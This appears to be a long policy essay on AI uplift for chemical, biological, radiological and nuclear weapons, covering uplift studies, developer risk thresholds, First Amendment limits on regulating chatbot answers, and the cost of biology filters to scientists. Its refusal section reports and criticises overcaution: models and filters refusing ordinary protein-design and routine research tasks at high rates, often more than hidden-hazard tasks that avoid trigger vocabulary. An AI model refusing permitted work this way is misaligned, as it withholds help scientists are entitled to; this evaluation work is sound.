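Researchers often test a model in a form that the public can't use. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio. Anthropic's testers mostly used a version of Mythos 5.1 that the company had not trained to refuse harmful requests. That version still refused occasionally, which may have lowered some scores.

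Testing a model without its safeguards gives an estimate of how much help the safeguards have to block, and some idea of what thieves could get from a stolen copy. Testing it with safeguards estimates what an ordinary customer can get, but the result may become outdated when the company changes a filter. RAND's volunteers used public models from 2023 that sometimes refused to help, which may explain part of that study's negative result.

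In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is less alarming than it looks because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a scientist might have asked for a legitimate reason, and because a person who did not mention a refusal may still have met one. The study also took place before companies introduced some of their stronger filters, which still vary in quality. SecureBio later found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%.

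| Study | Participants | Work | Models | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer problems | Mid-2025, safeguards on | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | Mid-2025, classifiers off | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Anthropic | 33 participants with doctorates | Written plans | Early 2026 | Score rose from 0.37 to 0.64 |

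### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most studies of how much AI helps have focused on biology, but Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, studied all four types of weapon. They recruited 527 people with limited training in the relevant science and asked them to write attack plans using either an unreleased model or an ordinary search engine. Some participants wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

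The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The revised chemical plans improved somewhat in their practical organisation but not in their science. The nuclear scenario concerned obtaining and moving material, so it could not show whether a model would help anyone build a bomb. Biological plans showed the least uplift, although biological weapons are the type that worries most researchers.

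| Type of weapon | Material uplift? | Model's teaching rated expert-level or better |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

In the chemical study, experts thought the model taught chemistry as well as a specialist in more than two-thirds of the cases they rated, but the plans people wrote with it were not materially better than plans written with a search engine. The model therefore gave what the state laws call "expert-level assistance" if that phrase refers to the quality of the advice, but apparently not if it refers to what the advice lets a beginner do.

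No one carried out the plans, so their chances of success are only experts' estimates. Amazon also designed the test and ran it on its own model, so it had an interest in the outcome, although it published an unwelcome result. Before releasing the model more widely, the company gave it further training on radiological requests and updated its filters. When the team tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the threshold.

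Other sources provide less evidence on chemistry, and that evidence is inconsistent. The AI Security Institute found that models overtook biologists with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions in 2024 and were far ahead by 2025, and that their performance in chemistry was catching up quickly. Anthropic reports that two of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero.

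### What the developers concluded

According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, in case the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. The company's tests for that decision had focused on biology.

OpenAI made a similar choice that summer. In its safety framework, a "High" rating in biology and chemistry means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known kind of threat. As a precaution, OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and then to GPT-5's reasoning model. The ratings triggered safeguards, but they are not proof that the models had passed the threshold.

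Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of weapon. It reaches CB-2, which covers new types, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A month earlier, it had found the CB-2 judgement much less clear for the more powerful Mythos 5, and concluded that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

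In September, Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached for Mythos 5.1, mainly because the model rarely had new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. The model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22%. Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe low with its safeguards in place, "but still not negligible". When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it described the model as highly capable for biology research.

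OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a "High" biological and chemical rating to all three models in that family, including the smallest and cheapest. A year earlier, OpenAI had given that rating to its most advanced new systems. Capabilities that justify special protection can apparently reach cheap models soon, so rules that cover only the largest models become less useful over time.

The companies run many of these tests themselves and decide what the results mean. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to test more people, develop new CB-2 tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments. Outside assessments would help because knowledge tests are becoming less informative. Once a model outscores every expert, a higher score on the same test is little help in judging whether a poorly trained person could carry out a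 plan.

Evidence from real misuse is scarcer still. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). Such cases can reveal worrying requests, but not how far the scientists would have got without Claude. The following month Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). His warning shows how seriously the British government takes the subject, but it doesn't measure uplift.

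### Is the information already public?

Some evidence supports critics of restrictions, who often argue that a model only repeats what anyone can find online. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper needed for the task. People without models scored 58% and people with models scored 53%, a difference that was not significant. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding the right source. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

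The other results count against the objection, because the comparison groups could already search the internet. In one written study, accuracy more than tripled with a model, and in another, the odds of writing a workable protocol rose almost fivefold. If access to public information were enough, adding a model should have made little difference. The novices without models got about 95% of the test questions wrong, even though they could search for the answers.

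The objection is therefore right about most of the facts a model supplies, but access to facts is not the only obstacle. So removing one dangerous fact from a model's answers may achieve little if the fact is easy to find, and refusing to diagnose a failed attempt could matter more. It is also hard to tell whether the state laws' exceptions for publicly available information cover help with selecting facts and fitting them to one person's problem.

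The objection remains stronger for hands-on work, where models gave beginners at most a modest advantage over the internet in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, models can lower some barriers by writing instructions and helping with failed experiments, but practical obstacles leave substantial uncertainty about how much models raise the real-world risk.

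## Does the First Amendment protect an AI's weapons instructions?

Even if a model's advice gives real uplift, a law against that advice lets the government decide what people may read. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply it to the states as well as to Congress. It binds only governments, so OpenAI may refuse any question it likes, but courts can strike down a law that orders the company to refuse if that law violates the amendment.

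People who raise this objection are usually more concerned about other speech than about weapons instructions. They worry that if a chatbot's words don't count as speech, a legislature that can ban weapons instructions can also ban criticism of the president. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares a government-controlled model to a Soviet library whose books officials could rewrite "quickly, silently, and at scale".

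### Whose speech would it be?

A free-speech claim needs a person whose rights the law has infringed, and a model isn't a person. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, sees no more reason to give free-speech rights to a chatbot than to a toaster. He found only one case about an animal's free-speech rights, in which a federal appeals court dismissed the rights of Blackie, a talking cat in Augusta, Georgia, in a 1983 footnote. A claim about a chatbot's answer therefore has to come from its developer or its user.

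Developers can claim that an AI's answer is their own speech. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, points out that companies choose the training data, adjust the model and build in safeguards, much as a newspaper's owners hire reporters and set editorial policy. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choice of posts as protected editing. He also cites a 1995 case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, whose organisers had free-speech rights even though they had not edited each marcher's message.

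The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a chatbot's answer is no more its developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents' speech. Developers, he says, want a model that can say almost anything, including things they know nothing about or would reject. He argues that the answer isn't the company's protected speech either, because a corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, and none of those people is speaking.

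The claim that a chatbot's answers are the developer's own speech is unusually weak for weapons instructions, whoever is right about chatbots in general. A company that bans weapons work and trains its model to refuse it can hardly say an answer that got through was its message, because its editorial choice was to refuse. A company that advertised an "uncensored" model could make the claim more plausibly, but its advertising would help a prosecutor prove that it meant to assist criminals. The publisher in *Rice v. Paladin* had conceded that it had such intent.

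Users can also claim to be speaking through the model. Volokh compares the model to a camera. Appeals courts have protected people who film the police because the recordings help them speak later. A novelist might likewise use a chatbot to draft a thriller about a poisoner. But the novel doesn't need working instructions, and someone who follows them in a laboratory isn't using them to speak.

### The right to read the answer

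Volokh thinks the best reason to protect a chatbot's output is that people want to read it. Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an essay for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Lyons (2026) applies the same reasoning to a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis or a tenant who asks about her rights.

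A law aimed at developers can also limit what users are able to read. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a bookseller was convicted of possessing an obscene book under a law that applied even if he did not know what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that booksellers who were liable for every book on their shelves would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold argues that developers facing vague duties would likewise have their models withhold lawful answers.

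Salib accepts that listeners have rights but considers them weak when the speaker has none. His main example is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak in the United States, and the government refused him entry. The Supreme Court agreed that the professors had an interest in hearing him but held that a legitimate reason for the refusal was enough to override it. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court similarly let California bar journalists from face-to-face interviews with prisoners they had chosen. Salib concludes that the government could restrict chatbot answers for any genuine and legitimate reason.

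Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* was mostly about immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser who already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. The reply is clever but incomplete, because courts have long given the government more freedom to turn people away at the border than to deport residents. Courts also defer heavily to prison officials. *Lamont*, which the government lost, is closer to an adult reading a chatbot's answer at home. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights.

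A court would therefore probably give chatbot users substantial rights as readers, though Sunstein considers the question open. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour strict AI regulation but advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection.

Even if the First Amendment protected AI output as fully as human speech, some answers could still be unlawful. Libel, extortion and criminal solicitation are unprotected when they come from a person, and Sunstein argues that the same is true when they come from a model. The dispute is then whether working weapons instructions are also unprotected. Volokh, one of the strongest defenders of AI speech, calls the status of speech that helps criminals "a difficult and unresolved question".

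### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

When a law restricts protected speech, a court's ruling on it often depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on television adverts that show cannabis is content-based, while a ban on all television adverts after 10 p.m. is content-neutral.

Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which normally means that no less restrictive measure would work. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. They must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that punishes one side of an argument, such as a ban on chatbots criticising the president, almost always fails.

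A ban on weapons instructions favors no viewpoint, but it singles out a subject. Salib cites *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which a city restricted where adult cinemas could open, to argue that strict scrutiny should not apply. The Supreme Court treated the city's rule as content-neutral because the city wanted to prevent crime near the cinemas and did not object to the films' ideas. Salib argues that a weapons rule likewise aims to prevent deaths.

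The comparison is strained because the danger of a weapons answer comes from what it teaches the reader, while the crime near the cinemas didn't depend on anyone learning from the films how to commit it. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court also held that a law that singles out a subject in its text faces strict scrutiny even if lawmakers' motives were innocent. If chatbot answers are protected speech, lawmakers should expect courts to apply strict scrutiny to a direct ban.

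Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but not always. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. No judge would doubt that preventing mass death is a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble showing that its rule was necessary.

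California lost a case over violent video games, *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), partly because it could not show that the games made children violent. A developer challenging a weapons rule could cite the laboratory trial in which beginners with models did no better at the core tasks than beginners with only the internet. The government could point to the written tests, on which models helped a great deal, and to newer models. It would also have to explain why synthesis screening, or prosecuting the people who misuse the answers, would not be enough.

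### Incitement and help for criminals

The best-known rule on dangerous speech fits weapons instructions badly. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of taking revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the words are meant to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to do so. A list of technical steps contains no call to act, and a reader might need months to follow it. Salib accepts that the government could rarely show that an AI's answer meets this test.

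However, *Brandenburg* concerned advocacy, and courts have often protected instructions less. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) notes that federal appeals courts have let the government punish people for spreading instructions on tax evasion, drug manufacture and contract killing. These courts have treated such instructions as partly conduct and applied something close to intermediate scrutiny.

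Another exception covers speech integral to criminal conduct, meaning words that form part of a crime, such as an offer to sell illegal drugs. It would cover someone who deliberately coaches a poisoner, because coaching is a way of taking part in the crime. But a developer whose model answers a stranger doesn't share the stranger's purpose, so neither this exception nor section 842(p) fits developers well.

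The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law forbids "material support", including training and expert advice, for foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court agreed that the law restricted speech based on its content, because it banned teaching the groups a specific skill but not sharing general knowledge with them.

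The Court upheld the law anyway. It called fighting terrorism an urgent objective of the highest order and did not require proof that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher think the reasoning would extend to AI help with biological weapons, though less easily to more speculative dangers such as a model escaping human control. If Congress may ban lessons in peaceful negotiation because they could indirectly help a violent group, a ban on lessons in making a weapon looks easier to defend. The distinction between a specific skill and general knowledge also resembles the one between helping someone troubleshoot a failed attempt and repeating a textbook.

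But the law in *Holder* applied only to people who knowingly worked with a designated group, and everyone remained free to praise the group independently. A ban on chatbot answers would affect every user, almost none of whom are terrorists. *Holder* therefore helps the government show that its interest is strong enough and that it need not wait for an imminent attack, but it helps less in showing that a rule for the general public is narrow.

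Salib made a bolder claim with two other law professors, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, while California was considering SB 1047. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they wrote that the capabilities the bill targeted would "almost certainly" fall under the exception for speech integral to crime or the one for speech that helps foreign terrorists. This is too confident, because both exceptions depend on the speaker's connection to the criminal, and a developer usually has none.

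### What the computer-code cases add

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and publishing a program online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein sued over Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him because programmers exchange ideas by reading source code. The ruling did not cover object code, the version that only a machine reads. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

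Later courts mostly agreed that code can be speech but still let the government regulate what the code does. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, treated the program as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the law targeted what the program did, and upheld an order against posting it. In 2008 an Arizona court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech.

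These cases support regulating a model's software more than regulating its answers. Unlike a program that unlocks a DVD, written instructions work only if the reader can understand and follow them. An AI agent that orders materials or runs a machine for its user is much more like the DVD program, so the government's case should get stronger as people delegate more laboratory work to models.

### What the court decided in *Garcia*

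The first prominent ruling on chatbot speech came in a case about a suicide rather than weapons. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, on claims including wrongful death and selling a defective product. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company asked the court to dismiss the case and compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects.

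On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. Courthouse News reported that she thought the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were. She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove.

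People on both sides have overstated the ruling. Conway declined "at this stage" to hold that chatbot output is speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's website. She thus left open whether chatbot output can be speech and recognised the readers' interest that Volokh considers most important, without deciding how much protection that interest gives. Other judges don't have to follow her.

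A higher court might have resolved the question, but the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties later settled. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) says he thinks strict scrutiny should have applied. Garcia's lawyers described the problem as faulty design, but he thinks the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said.

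Later rulings have concerned social media, not chatbots. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court treated Barrett's questions as answers. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on personalised feeds for children. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the court protected a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. If other judges accept that distinction, developers may find it harder to claim a model's automated answers as their own speech.

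Two Florida lawsuits could produce a more relevant ruling. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to bring similar cases (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*). In the other lawsuit, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her case involves guns, but it raises the same issue of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's help with a violent crime.

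### Four rules in court

How a weapons rule would fare depends on what it requires, as well as on which theory of AI speech a court accepts.

| Rule | Likely test if AI answers are fully protected | Likely test if Salib is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain answers | Strict scrutiny | A legitimate reason, or intermediate scrutiny |
| Duty to maintain safeguards | Disputed, and probably strict if the duty names forbidden content | Intermediate scrutiny or less |
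| Ban on publishing model weights | Disputed, with the code cases favouring intermediate scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Compelled disclosure of risk plans | Lenient for plain facts, stricter for opinions | The same, because the company itself is speaking |

A ban on certain answers is the rule most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. To survive strict scrutiny, it would have to cover only practical help with a weapon that could kill many people, and exclude education and history. Salib himself recommends limiting such rules to material assistance and leaving chemistry in general alone. An exception for publicly available information would also help, because the government would struggle to show a compelling need to suppress what people can find in a library. But if developers can't tell what "substantially similar form" means, they may block lawful answers to be safe, and a court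 may find the ban too vague.

*Smith v. California* would also be a serious obstacle to a law that made developers liable for every forbidden answer, however hard they tried to prevent them. Volokh thinks courts might allow liability for knowingly distributing information that helps criminals, but probably not for doing so negligently. A company that knew its model kept giving one dangerous answer and did nothing would face a much greater risk of liability than one surprised by a single failure.

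A law that requires safeguards doesn't punish a company for one bad answer. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that SB 1047 would have survived intermediate scrutiny. The bill would have required developers either to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their use. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. They added that officials could still violate the First Amendment by rejecting certificates unread or by deliberately setting impossible standards.

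Barthold rejects this approach, arguing that when a product's purpose is to produce speech, a duty of care is "a duty to censor". He has a point, since a safeguard against weapons instructions works by stopping a model from giving certain answers. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that tests and filters for biological risk will probably depend on content, and that safety training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Still, a duty of care lets a company choose its own methods and leaves more room for honest mistakes, so it should discourage less lawful speech than a ban with a penalty for each answer.

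A ban on publishing a model's weights raises the question of whether those billions of numbers can be speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say they almost never are, because no person writes or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. He sees weights as an encoded collection of human speech that reflects its makers' choices. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ from one trained on MSNBC. He would apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models.

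Paradis is right that unreadable data can carry speech. But weights also have a function, and the code cases let the government regulate what a program does even when the program is speech. A court following *Corley* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that barred publishing only those models with a demonstrated ability to help make a CBRN weapon. A rule based on computing power would be easier to call content-neutral, but it would fit the danger less well because it would also cover harmless models.

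A requirement that officials approve each release in advance would also have to satisfy the rules on prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. A licensing system for speech normally needs clear standards, quick decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could meet these conditions. They are less hopeful about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The judge in the *Progressive* case found that publishing information about the hydrogen bomb met that standard, but a court might want stronger evidence about AI than courts have seen so far.

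Disclosure requirements restrict the least speech, but they are the only one of these rules under which the company itself is indisputably speaking. Courts give the government the most freedom when it requires a company to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. Lyons expects many transparency rules to face only intermediate scrutiny. Barthold would limit the lenient test for factual disclosures to advertising and similar commercial dealings.

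A company could argue that SB 53 makes it publish opinions, since whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The state could answer that a biology test and its result are facts, unlike those politically contested categories. SB 53 also lets each company write its own plan and redact parts of it. Courts will probably uphold such disclosure rules, especially where they require test results and incident reports and don't make the company describe its product as dangerous.

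### Narrow rules and broad ones

Defenders of AI speech usually give political examples of what they fear. Volokh imagines a state restricting what chatbots say about abortion or climate change, Sunstein imagines a ban on negative statements about the president, and Barthold imagines an order to refuse questions about immigration enforcement. In each case the government would gain by keeping citizens from hearing an argument. It gains no such advantage when a chatbot refuses to troubleshoot a chemical weapon, because citizens can still hear every opinion they could hear before.

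The government can also restrict these instructions while leaving almost all other speech alone. People can still argue that their country should build more nuclear weapons, read about past attacks or criticise biodefence spending. The harm the government wants to prevent is about as serious as any a court will consider, and under *Holder* it can act before an attack is imminent. No other restriction on chatbot answers has all these advantages to the same degree.

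That is why many people who want strong protection for AI speech can accept a narrow weapons rule. Paradis writes that existing law would support bans on AI systems giving instructions for making illegal drugs or for contract killing. Lyons leaves the traditional exceptions in place. Barthold is more suspicious of regulation but open to the idea that a state could forbid a model from persuading minors to kill themselves. At a congressional briefing in September 2026, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also rejected both the view that all AI output is speech and the view that none of it is (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026)).

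They can still oppose a rule with a popular aim if they think it is too broad. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people in photographs. On Techdirt, Masnick wrote that society should shun these tools and judge the people who use them to sexualise others, but he called the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Barthold similarly objects that a New York bill to stop chatbots from giving substantive medical or legal advice would also stop them from explaining a statute.

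A weapons law could also restrict too much speech. If it forbade chatbots to discuss chemical weapons at all, they couldn't tell a resident whether an old weapons depot nearby was safe, or tell a voter why the government had kept it. A court could strike down that law and uphold a ban on working instructions without contradicting itself.

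## What do the restrictions cost scientists and open-model developers?

To act on the broad agreement that AI shouldn't help with weapons of mass destruction, developers need software that classifies each request within moments. The software has only the request and any attached files, with no information about the laboratory, its safety committee or the person's reasons for asking. Its mistakes mostly hinder biologists and chemists. Developers of open-weight models have a different problem, since they can't run a filter on other people's computers.

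### How often models refuse ordinary science

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with designing proteins, which biologists do to invent drugs and industrial enzymes. The requests came in sets of three that described the same kind of legitimate research but named different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under strict controls. The researchers also wrote 15 openly harmful requests, which they have not published, to check whether each model would refuse them.

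| Model | Refusals, ordinary human proteins | Refusals, most sensitive proteins | Refusals, openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused less than 7% of the requests about ordinary human proteins. The exceptions were four Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Opus 4.7 was much stricter than Opus 4.6, but 21 of the 23 requests that only the newer model refused were about ordinary proteins. The added strictness may have caught disguised requests that this test did not include. Grok's results suggest that a model can be strict about dangerous subjects without blocking routine protein work, at least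 when users say openly what they are working on.

Attackers have no reason to reveal that a task is hazardous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in the attached data. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

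That comparison makes the filters look slightly worse than they are, because the routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen" and the researchers wrote the hazardous ones to avoid such words. But a careful attacker would avoid them too. Combinations that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other, which suggests they were reacting to vocabulary. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model declined another 4%.

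Wintermute and colleagues point out that a model that refuses a routine task is stricter than the journal that published the work, though they don't argue that an ideal model would accept every such task. A refusal is also more disruptive when a model works as an agent, because one refused step can stop a multi-step project. Weidener and colleagues cite another protein-design test in which three of six leading models refused every task.

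There is less evidence about chemistry. Weidener and colleagues mention an older test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions about controlled substances, while a model from the French company Mistral tried to answer all of them.

Companies have released newer models since these tests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. The same page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Both can be true because Anthropic intends its filter to block dual-use work. It therefore doesn't count a virologist's blocked dual-use request as a false positive, but it would count a blocked question about a blood test, for example.

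### Why an accurate filter still stops mostly innocent people

Suppose a million people ask a model biology questions in a month, and ten of them want to make a weapon. If a filter stops 90% of the malicious users and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else, it stops nine malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, or about 1,100 innocent users for each malicious one.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of users who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious users the filter stops, and *f* the share of innocent users it wrongly stops, then:

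share of stopped users who are malicious = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the result depends heavily on *f*, the share of innocent users the filter stops. The table changes only *f* and keeps the other hypothetical numbers the same.

| Innocent users wrongly stopped | Number of innocent users stopped | Malicious users stopped | Malicious share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
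| 20% | About 200,000 | 9 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 110 |

The filter may still be worth having. If each wrongly stopped user loses half an hour, 10,000 of them lose 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. Preventing a mass poisoning would easily justify that loss. It is harder to say whether any of the nine malicious users would have succeeded with the model's help, and the uplift studies leave wide room for disagreement. The lost time is also less evenly spread than the example implies, because the filter will stop the same few virologists repeatedly.

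Such a low share also makes a blocked question poor evidence of guilt. If a company with the 1% filter reported every user whose question was blocked to the police, it would report more than 1,000 innocent people for each malicious one.

Developers would also need a lot of testing to show that a filter makes few mistakes. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a proposed system for screening AI agents' plans to edit genomes. In testing, the system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. Even if those plans were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 1.03% at 95% confidence, which is close to the rate in the middle row of the table. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 independent plans without a single mistake. But 280 of the 288 plans differed only in the name of the gene, so they weren't independent, and the true error rate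 could be higher still.

### What happens to a blocked question

Anthropic knew that Fable 5's original, very wide filter would frustrate biologists with false positives. The alternative was to delay the model's release to everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the filter.

Passing a blocked question to a weaker model hurts the user less than refusing to answer it, because the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Averaged over many sciences, that loss can be small, though it will be far more noticeable to a toxicologist than to an astronomer. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

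The restrictions also cause smaller annoyances. The checks cover files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its filter blocks before the model answers. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive, but by the arithmetic above, nearly everyone who pays it is probably innocent.

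### Vetted access and who can get it

Scientists who need the blocked help can ask a developer to vet them for access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions.

OpenAI's separate scheme for its mainline models is open only to organisations. On the application form, OpenAI asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. Most customers must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund.

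A large drug company already has a security department and lawyers who can review such a contract. A three-person start-up or a university in a poor country may have neither, and an independent researcher can't apply at all.

Anthropic opened its strongest models to biologists more slowly. In August 2026, it offered academic laboratories new plans in *Expanding support for scientists*, but still limited biologists and chemists to the weaker Opus models. It was then setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. That may deter a company with an unpatented drug or a hospital with patient records. Anthropic is developing a version of the monitoring that stores the data on the customer's own systems.

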